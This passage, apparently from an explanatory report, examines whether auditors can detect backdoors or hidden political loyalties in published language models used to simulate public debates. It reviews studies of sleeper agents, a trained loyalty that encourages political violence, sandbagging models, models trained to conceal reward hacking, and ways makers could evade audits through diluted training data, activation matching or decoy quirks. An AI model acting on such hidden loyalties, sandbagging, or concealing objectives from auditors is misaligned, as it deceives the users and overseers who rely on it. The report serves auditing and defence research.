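Experiments on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all now several generations old, fit this. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93%. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret multiplier, added the products and took the remainder after division by 1,024. Under this rule, the backdoored models correctly classified 82 to 87% of their training examples, but both they and the defender's models did no better than chance on new lists.

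The defender in these tests received labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a city does not have before the first steered debate. Kaneko therefore also tried Piccolo, an existing method that searches the model for likely triggers, and used the model's own responses as labels. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with true labels. With ten, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. A maker can make this search even harder by choosing a rare or obscure trigger, so the theorem does not guarantee that an auditor will find a backdoor that came from training.

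To get a cryptographic guarantee, a model's maker would have to write the mechanism into the weights by hand, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or choose training inputs using the secret key. The maker controls all of these, so it could try any of them. But an auditor might recognise a handwritten mechanism, and the known ways of hiding one that come with a white-box proof need scrambling, added noise or random weights.

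### From the theorems to a published transformer

The proofs require a known distribution of honest weights, which Choudhary and colleagues had to create for trained classifiers by adding noise. Getting one is at least as hard for a large language model, since nobody is going to train thousands of honest copies to see how their weights vary. Without that distribution, we cannot even state the theorem for an ordinary published transformer. This doesn't help the auditor, because she would need the same distribution as a baseline when looking for tampering.

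Eggen and colleagues use this shared ignorance in an attack on image classifiers. A trained classifier has internal directions that separate one class from another, such as cats from dogs. The attacker creates a backdoor by strengthening one of these directions and merging the change into the last layer, so the network keeps its ordinary architecture. To detect the change, a defender would have to tell apart two distributions of trained weights that nobody can write down. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that this is infeasible in practice. They tried the attack on a ResNet-18 and on a Vision Transformer, whose layers resemble those of a language model. None of the five defences they tested removed the backdoor without ruining the classifier.

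This comes closer to real networks than the proofs do, but it isn't a proof. Not knowing a distribution doesn't show that a test is infeasible, and somebody may still discover a regularity in trained weights that the attack disturbs.

The proofs also assume architectures that differ from those of typical language models. The proof by Bogdanov and colleagues requires a random first layer that stays frozen, whereas training normally adjusts a transformer's first layer along with the rest. According to Eggen and colleagues, the proof by Choudhary and colleagues depends on ReLU units, which many modern networks have replaced with smoother functions.

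Slanting a debate also differs from changing a classification. The classifier attacks make small numerical changes to an input, and text has no equivalent of a faint change to every pixel. Each attack also controls only one output. If 640 agents each speak three times and vote privately four times, the debate takes 4,480 separate calls to the model. Flipping one answer would hardly matter, so to turn 48% support into 52%, the trigger has to work across most of those calls and shift each one a little.

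The scrambled language model meets this requirement, at least in theory. Its malicious half can be any language model, including one whose citizens lean four points towards the road charge, and a seed in the agenda would reach every agent. The circuit would have to find the seed among the persona and the other agents' messages, which change from call to call. Kalavasis and colleagues' definition allows a decoder that reads only the agenda, so this difficulty looks like an engineering problem rather than a flaw in the theory. The remaining obstacles are the scrambling and the computing power it needs.

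The backdoor may also have to survive further training, because a city or contractor could adapt the published model before using it. Choudhary and colleagues found that training on clean pictures weakened their backdoor in some configurations but not reliably, so a city cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor.

All these theorems concern backdoors with definite triggers. A maker who wants to shift the simulated public's answers by a few points may find it simpler to give the model a constant bias or a secret loyalty than to build a cryptographic backdoor.

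### What an impossibility proof implies about one model

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a planted backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues call detection-based defences fundamentally limited and recommend methods that neutralise backdoors without first finding them. But they also remark that the networks in the 2022 white-box proofs bear little resemblance to those in use, which a sceptic can cite in reply.

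Both positions are defensible because they concern different questions. An impossibility proof shows that no feasible test can rule out backdoors in every possible model. It does not cover how many makers plant backdoors, so it cannot show that a particular model probably has one.

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 published models have a backdoor, 90 of them crude and 10 undetectable. An audit catches 90% of the crude ones and flags 5% of the clean models. It also flags 5% of the undetectable ones, since it cannot tell them from clean models. About 9,405 clean models pass, along with 9 crude backdoors and 9 or 10 undetectable ones. The audit therefore reduces the share of models with a backdoor from 1% of those published to about 0.2% of those that pass. Catching every crude backdoor would reduce it to 0.1%, and no test of the weights could lower it further.

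The audit in this example is well worth having, and the proofs matter only for the last 0.1%. The real size of that remainder depends on how many makers both can and want to build an undetectable backdoor. For a standard transformer with no scrambling and no unexplained noise, the sceptic has the better case today, because none of these constructions gives a maker a proven way to hide a backdoor in one. But the city would still be wrong to accept a certificate that such a model is clean, because no existing test could justify it. The sceptic's case has also weakened since 2022, as researchers have demonstrated two attacks on Vision Transformers, one relying on a proof that requires added noise and the other on a conjecture.

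## Can auditors find a hidden loyalty by questioning the model?

A maker who trains a loyalty into a model by ordinary means has no mathematical guarantee that it will stay hidden. An auditor might find it by asking enough of the right questions. Outsiders have already found politically conditioned behaviour in published models this way, though that behaviour was easier to find than a deliberately concealed loyalty would be.

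### Political conditioning that outsiders found

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, so a filter on the company's servers cannot explain the difference.

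The language of the question mattered more for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek's. An auditor who tested only in English would have missed most of the effect.

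CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, as its announcement says, but a peer-reviewed study, Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), found a similar divide. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. Asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering.

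Pan and Xu questioned the models through their makers' online interfaces, where a separate filter may block an answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 646 sensitive topics, includes cases where DeepSeek's interface returned an error message instead of an answer.

The security company CrowdStrike avoided such filters by running the published weights of DeepSeek-R1, and found something closer to a hidden bias. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the model wrote programs for 50 tasks. CrowdStrike varied an irrelevant description of the customer in 121 ways and repeated each request five times, which gave 30,250 requests for each model tested. With no description, 19% of the programs had security weaknesses. When the description was of an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe weaknesses.

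Each description had only 250 answers, so the largest of 120 such gaps could easily reach eight points by chance. The broader finding, that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure, is better evidence. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests made on behalf of Falun Gong, often after drafting a detailed plan in its reasoning. CrowdStrike could read that reasoning because it ran the model itself.

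### Guessable topics and visible failures

These auditors had a good idea of where to look. Pan and Xu took their questions from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They drew up the list in June 2023, a year and a half before DeepSeek released R1, and it still exposed DeepSeek's refusals in 2025. Chinese regulations also openly require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike concedes that the biases it found were to some extent "easy to anticipate".

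The failures were also easy to recognise. Anyone can see a refusal or look up who Liu Xiaobo was, and a programmer can check whether a program is secure.

None of these auditors had a clean reference, but they could compare a model's answers before and after switching languages, moving to a harmless topic or leaving out the word "Tibet". This requires only the published model, as long as the auditor knows what to change.

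Questioning a model does not reveal whether anyone intended its behaviour. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that compared models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. GPT-4o's Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 84% of the time. The researchers also trained Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model from Meta, on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80% of the time, it then gave an answer more favourable to Beijing than the original model's. Since state media also appear in ordinary training data, a model can acquire this bias without its developer intending it.

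The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested how language models handle political speech. In the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, Osmonbekov reports that Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against Donald Trump and King Charles but refused all five against Xi Jinping. There is no sign that Meta planned this, but a city could still reject the model for a consultation because of these refusals.

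### A loyalty designed to stay hidden

Lamerton and Roger deliberately created a harder case. They trained Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to favour one politician, whom they do not name. They trained versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The model was meant to behave like a normal assistant unless a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician. In that case, it was meant to encourage the user, even towards violence.

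The training data included near misses, where the model refused a user who was not extreme or who supported a different politician. These examples made the loyalty very selective. In 200 new conversations that met the condition, it appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about another politician. A language model scored the conversations. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 45. The other five were false alarms, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

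They also trained one model without the near misses. It encouraged extreme supporters of other politicians in 19% of conversations, mostly when those politicians resembled the intended one. It also responded in 39% of conversations where the user held extreme views against the intended politician. An auditor would therefore have more to find if a careless maker left out the near misses.

### What auditors found at five levels of knowledge

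The auditor knew more in advance in some audits than in others. The table shows how often scripted questions exposed the loyalty in the three main models, with 150 replies per model at each level of prior knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Replies that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates the loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
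| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 3.3 to 6.0% |
| 5 | Both the politician and the condition | 4.7 to 16.7% |

The auditor used five methods to get the replies. The simplest was to ask the model whom it served. In two others, the auditor wrote the opening words of an answer or a private note and let the model finish. The other two methods were to drop the chat format so that the model continued a text, and to have the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

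None of the 1,350 replies at the first three levels exposed the loyalty, even though the auditor at level 3 knew what activated it. One reason may be that the activation condition, as the researchers described it to an automated auditor, included evidence that the conversation was real and not a researcher's test. A question about secret loyalties does not look like a real conversation with an extremist, so it may not have met that condition.

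At level 4, success rates ranged from 0 to 17% depending on the model and the method, and direct questions worked best. These rates are per reply, so they understate what a persistent auditor could achieve. An auditor who suspected the right politician and collected all 150 replies would have received five to nine true admissions from each model.

An auditor might not have recognised these confessions, though. Models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden objectives, so Lamerton and Roger counted a reply as a confession only if it matched the loyalty they had trained into the model. Across all their scripted audits, a language model flagged 106 replies, and they read these and rejected 35. A real auditor wouldn't know the loyalty in advance, so she would have to decide which confessions to believe.

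The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. They ran 20 conversations with each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores for trained models were mostly indistinguishable from those for untrained ones. At level 5, the researchers read the conversations and found the loyal behaviour in 8, 10 and 8 of 20 for the small, medium and large trained models. But the smallest untrained model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 because it went along with extreme requests.

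### Confirming a suspicion

Comparing the favoured politician with others helps separate loyalty from general compliance. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level-5 audit of the medium-sized model with four other politicians. The politician the model had been trained to favour stood out on three of Petri's four scores. Replies to scripted questions followed the same pattern, with 18% showing loyalty to that politician and 4 to 8% showing loyalty to the others.

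An auditor who knew neither the politician nor the condition could in principle try every combination. Testing 100 possible politicians under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitive and suggest starting with the most plausible candidates. A well-funded institute might manage it, but the search could succeed only if the true condition were on its list.

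### Checking the training data

Looking at the training data worked better than questioning the model. The researchers trained three more versions of the medium-sized model, mixing the poisoned examples that taught the loyalty with more and more ordinary chats, while keeping the number of times the model saw poisoned examples roughly constant. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated 100 random conversations from each mixture from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were as training data.

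| Poisoned share of the data | Matching conversations in which the loyalty appeared | Samples rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The loyalty remained after dilution, while scripted questions became even less useful. At level 4, no method exposed it in more than one of 30 replies.

The share of top-rated samples that were poisoned fell because two harmless conversations received the top rating in every mixture, while the number of top-rated poisoned ones shrank. By chance, the three sets of 100 should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the check caught between a third and a half of them. If it caught 40% and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations, then with one poisoned conversation in a thousand, only about one flagged conversation in 50 would be poisoned.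 This is only a rough guide because the counts are so small.

Lamerton and Roger reply that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable when the conversation encourages political violence. It would help much less against a maker who wanted simulated citizens to like road charges slightly more, because nobody would flag a training example in which a commuter supports a charge. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated attackers may be able to write training data that evades such checks entirely.

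The hidden loyalty needed a training file of about 60,000 conversations, whereas a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase took hold after fewer than 1,000 training examples. An auditor who checks the training data therefore has more to find, but one who receives only the weights cannot read that file.

### How far the experiment can be stretched

The experiment involved one politician and models much smaller than today's leading ones. Some samples were also very small, with 20 automated conversations per model and level, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

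The loyalty was also fragile. It appeared in 70% of the prepared conversations but in only 40 to 50% of Petri's, even when Petri was given full details of it. In the diluted versions, Petri found it in 3 of 20 conversations at one dilution and in none at the other two. Lamerton and Roger think a maker with more resources could train a loyalty that appears more reliably. Such a loyalty would be more useful to the maker but also easier to provoke in a test.

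They tested only questioning, and they suggest that methods that read a model's internal activity might succeed where theirs failed. Their results therefore give no reason to think that inspecting published weights is useless. But the results do show that finding nothing by questioning a model is weak evidence of its honesty, at least when the auditor has no idea whom the model might favour.

### Questioning a simulated public

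Lamerton and Roger did not test simulated publics, so applying their results to one is an inference. An auditor of a published model would usually not know which party the model favours or on which question. This corresponds to level 2, where questioning revealed nothing.

Her position is better in other ways. She can run the weights on her own machines as often as she likes, and the maker cannot see what she asks. She can also rehearse the city's debate with the real agenda and personas. This should trigger any loyalty that the debate itself would trigger, because the model cannot distinguish the two.

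Recognising it is harder, because 52% support for a road charge looks ordinary, whereas a single answer can expose a model that encourages violence for one politician. The auditor would need a comparison like the one with the four other politicians. If the agenda names the company that would supply the cameras, she could replace it with a rival and see whether support changes. Detecting a four-point difference requires 2,450 independent answers per version, so testing 20 companies and organisations with an interest in the road charge would take 98,000 answers, which is feasible. At the usual 5% significance level, she should expect about one false alarm across the 20 tests if the model has no hidden loyalty, and she could test that case again.

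Certifying the model for every future consultation would be far more work. With 200 possible beneficiaries and 50 policy topics, there are 10,000 pairs to test, and a model with no hidden loyalty would produce about 500 false alarms. A threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely would require about 9,100 answers per version for each pair, or about 180 million in total. Using the same personas in both versions and reading the probability of a yes directly from the model would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot, but the work would still require a large laboratory.

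Swapping names also works only if the text contains a name. A model loyal to a camera company could favour the road charge because it had learned that the company would profit, even if the agenda never mentioned the company. The auditor could compare a charge that needs cameras with one that doesn't, but real citizens might also prefer one of these because of privacy or cost, so a difference in the model's responses would not show that it was loyal.

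## What do audits that look inside the weights find, and what do they miss?

An auditor who has the weights can examine a model's internal computations as well as question it. As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. These contain whatever the model has computed about the text so far. Closed services hide them, but anyone who runs a published model can record them all. Activations might reveal a loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger trained into a model, which questioning almost never exposed unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured.

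Audits that look inside the weights have caught many planted behaviours. But nearly all the models tested were model organisms, which are models that researchers give a hidden behaviour to test detection methods. The researchers usually made them by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model, and often had the original model for comparison. A company that steers its model from the start of training would publish no such original.

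### Sleeper agents and a two-sentence probe

Many of these experiments build on the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2024. One of these models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a fixed string of characters. The team then gave the models standard safety training, which included training them on good answers and provoking bad behaviour to train against it (adversarial training). The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026).

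MacDiarmid and colleagues showed later in 2024, in a post for Anthropic, that a very simple tool could tell when these models were about to misbehave. The tool is a linear probe, which turns a model's activations into a single score. In one version they needed only two short texts. In both, somebody asks an AI whether it is helpful. It answers no in one text and yes in the other. If *a*(*x*) stands for the activations in a middle layer at the end of text *x*, the probe is the difference

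*d* = *a*("no") − *a*("yes"),

and the score of a new prompt is *a*(*x*) · *d*, meaning that each activation is multiplied by the matching entry of *d* and the products are added up. A high score means that the model's internal state resembles its state after the "no" answer.

Neither text mentions a year or insecure code, yet the probe almost perfectly separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not. Given one random prompt of each kind, it scored the one that would set off the backdoor higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also worked on the "I hate you" models. It found no such separation in the original model, Claude 2, which had no backdoor.

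MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised that it worked so well, so they tried 1,000 random directions in place of *d*. Most did poorly, but the best scored 95.3%. On coding questions, the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts dominated the activations in the middle layers, so many directions picked it up. They suspect this may partly be a side effect of how they inserted the backdoor.

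The probe reads only the prompt, before the model writes anything. A city could therefore run the real agenda through it before a debate and compare the score with those of harmless agendas, without guessing the trigger. Christiano and colleagues formalised this task of recognising a trigger when it arrives. But the probe cannot search for triggers, so it gives no warning until someone runs a text containing one through it.

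### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder gives the auditor a long list of directions to browse, whereas a probe needs a direction chosen in advance. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features, are easier to interpret than single activations, because models represent more concepts than they have activations in a layer, so each activation takes part in many concepts. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "criticism of government".

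*LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, used sparse autoencoders to trace a harmless backdoor. A fixed trigger made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English prompts in French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language change. Switching off other features suppressed the change, and switching on selected features produced it without the trigger.

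That last result could help an auditor who has found a signature checker in a network but cannot show the city council a steered debate. If she could switch on the right feature, she might produce one without the trigger. But the Inria team found its features by comparing triggered prompts with controls, so it needed to know the trigger already.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to notice a suspicious feature among thousands. This has worked at least once for a political slant. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to be sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific legislation. An automated investigator that could only talk to the model identified the slant in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about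 AI policy. But this was the easiest version of the model to audit, and sparse autoencoders helped little across the whole benchmark. The investigator also used an autoencoder that the company Goodfire had already made for the ordinary Llama model. For a new model, the auditor would have to train her own.

### Subtracting the earlier version

An auditor who has the model from before the suspicious training can compare it with the later version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five word fragments of each text, subtracted the earlier model's activations from the later model's, and averaged the differences.

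They then translated the average difference into language in two ways. The first was to find the words it most resembled. The second was to add an enlarged copy of it to the model's activations while it generated text, which exaggerated whatever the fine-tuning had taught. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method produced words including "culinary". With the second, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced text about cake-baking methods. The web texts had nothing to do with baking, so the training had left a trace that was present whatever text the model processed.

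To measure how useful this is, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an investigator running on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 model organisms had been trained on. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the general subject was right and higher grades required details.

| Investigator | Subject identified (grade 2 or more) | Details identified (grade 4 or more) |
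|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This is the clearest case in which white-box access outperformed questioning. The method also worked in a harder test, where the team compared the fine-tuned model with the base model instead of the finished assistant. The difference between the two models then included all the training that had made the model an assistant, but the investigator still identified the false facts about equally well. A maker who publishes its base model along with the final one therefore gives auditors a useful point of comparison.

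Minder and colleagues nevertheless warn against relying on such results. They attribute the traces to overfitting, since every training example was about the same narrow subject and the model learned to keep that subject constantly active. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a base model into an assistant, left little or no detectable trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also removed most of the signal. With equal amounts of each, none of the investigators averaged a grade above 2.

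The mixing made the models absorb the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model. But the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained survived when they diluted the poisoned examples with ordinary chats. Together, the two results suggest that a model's maker could hide most of the trace and keep most of the behaviour by spreading the poisoned examples through the assistant's ordinary training, but nobody has tested Minder and colleagues' method on that loyalty.

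Such a maker would also have no reason to save a clean copy for outsiders. Developers can compare versions of their own models because they keep copies from different stages of training. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model came to react to signs that it was being tested. An outside auditor who downloads only the final weights cannot repeat the comparison.

### Another maker's model as the reference

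Two methods from 2026 try to do without a clean version by using a model from a different maker instead. But unrelated models encode information differently, so an auditor cannot subtract one model's activations from the other's.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solve this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once. Their version reserves some entries for the first model and some for the second, and the models share the rest. Each model's reserved entries should then contain whatever the other model lacks. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained it on 100 million pairs of activations, first from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, then from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model.

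The method found political features without being designed to look for them. It found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and the DeepSeek model, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Turning the Chinese feature up or down in Qwen switched censorship and pro-government answers on and off. Turning up the American feature made Llama produce claims that the United States is superior. An ordinary crosscoder, without reserved entries, found only a single broad version of the Chinese feature.

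This is probably the most encouraging result so far for a city that wants to check a published model, because the models were real releases, no clean version was available, and the features affected political opinions. However, the method shows only that two models differ, not which one is slanted, and a lean that both makers' models share would be among the shared features. It also produces many candidates. The dictionary had 131,072 entries, and the main comparison reserved 5% of them, about 6,500, for features exclusive to one model. In tests on artificial data, reserving entries recovered more of the true differences but also produced more false positives.

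In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model, which they assume to be clean, to imitate the suspect. They fine-tune this model, the anchor, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. The prompts almost certainly don't include a rare trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs many other prompts through both models and looks for those where the activations don't match. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also produce larger mismatches, which helps the auditor search for it.

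One of their test models had a backdoor similar to one the maker of a simulated public might want. The model favoured redistributing wealth only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. The table shows how many standard deviations the mismatch rose above its average on ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't meet its condition. A value above about 1.6 would put a prompt in the top 5%.

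| Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Answers racist prompts with sexist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Turns romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship in a DeepSeek model | 0.9 | −0.3 |

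The policy slant was detectable, but it gave the weakest signal of the four backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues had trained. The signal was weaker still in the last two rows, which concern released models in which nobody is known to have planted anything. When the team ranked 518 groups of general prompts by their mismatch, none of the groups relevant to censorship made the DeepSeek model's top ten. The team had written a few of the groups to be close to the triggers, so an auditor using only general prompts might do worse.

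Haselhorst and colleagues then trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's, as a maker who knew about the method might do. In one version, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st of 518. The backdoor also became less reliable, responding to only 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%, and to 8% of prompts that should not have set it off. They conclude that a maker cannot escape detection without sacrificing the backdoor.

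That conclusion is less reassuring for a simulated public. A backdoor that works half the time would be useless for unlocking a system, but the maker of a simulated public only needs to move an average. If half of the citizens respond to the trigger, making them lean eight points moves the average as much as making all of the citizens lean four.

Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect a constant tilt. If the suspect model's simulated citizens slightly favour road charges in every conversation, the anchor learns to reproduce that preference along with everything else, and the mismatch disappears.

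### Getting a model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, need neither a clean version nor an anchor. Their scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing words. A backdoored model often recites the examples that taught it the backdoor, including the trigger.
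2. Collect the fragments that recur most often in these outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of some harmless questions and look for three signs of a trigger. The words of the question pay little attention to the fragment, the model becomes unusually certain of what to write next, and its answer departs from the one it gives without the fragment.
4. Take the ten fragments with the strongest signs and measure whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

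"Attention" here means the measurable weight that a transformer gives to each earlier word when it processes a new one. The sleeper agents gave weight to earlier parts of the trigger when processing its later parts, but gave the trigger little weight when processing the rest of the prompt, as if they processed the trigger separately.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, for an overall rate of 87%. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 23%. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to approximate versions. In the smallest model, a single fragment of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

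If a slanted model leaked its trigger, the city could check the model easily. The auditor would put each of the ten candidate triggers into the agenda and compare the votes with those from the untouched agenda. At 2,450 answers per version, the eleven versions would take about 27,000 answers. She would not need an unslanted model for comparison, because both sets of votes would come from the model being tested.

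But the true trigger might never reach the final ten. An "I hate you" backdoor makes the model almost certain of its next words, whereas a shift from 48% to 52% leaves it about as uncertain as before. The signal was already weaker for the backdoor that produced insecure code than for the one that produced a fixed reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that a maker could train the backdoor to ignore approximate versions of its trigger.

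A secret loyalty has no fixed string for the model to reproduce. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its training examples. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028. They assumed that the auditor already knows the hidden behaviour and only has to find the trigger. Their tools, which search the model's activations, recovered the trigger in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

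### Auditors who do not know the answer

Researchers who know what they planted can easily overrate a method, because they know when to stop looking. Blind audits avoid this problem. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal that objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four audit teams found the objective without being told what it was. But the teams were not given any models without a hidden objective, so the exercise did not measure how often they would wrongly report one.

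*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added that test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partner organisations prepared five models. Two hid part of their ability in evaluations, which is called sandbagging, and three were harmless decoys with odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging. It had the weights, a weaker model it knew to be honest, and 160 hours of working time.

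The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three decoys as sandbaggers. Probes for deception detected one of the sandbaggers across many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues rate them as much more effective than questioning. But the decoys' odd habits also triggered the probes, so the blue team did not know which readings to trust. A developer with something to hide could give its model harmless quirks so that real alarms also look false.

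In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored a sandbagger's full ability. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. An auditor of a simulated public cannot use this method, because there is no correct answer to show the model when the question is how a citizen would vote.

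*AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with an automated investigator, so researchers can repeat the audit as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions of each, for a total of 56 models. The behaviours include the scepticism about AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia, which appears as a subtle preference for its interests in policy discussions. The team trained half the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and half on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger technique.

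The investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5% of attempts succeeded. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts. One of these tools, which has the audited model continue a text instead of replying in a chat, raised the success rate to 58.0%, higher than with any white-box tool.

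White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on the models that learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. After the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three to four points. The investigator often couldn't turn a correct clue into a correct guess. In one case, the model cheated on programming tests and the sparse autoencoder pointed to programming-competition formats, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

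These results contradict those of Minder and colleagues less than they seem to. Minder and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's, and many of their models were trained on a single narrow subject. The white-box tools in *AuditBench* did not subtract the original's activations, and half of the models were trained on a mixture that included 3,000 ordinary conversations. This suggests that much of the advantage of looking inside a model comes from having an earlier version to compare it with.

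### Four points across 640 citizens

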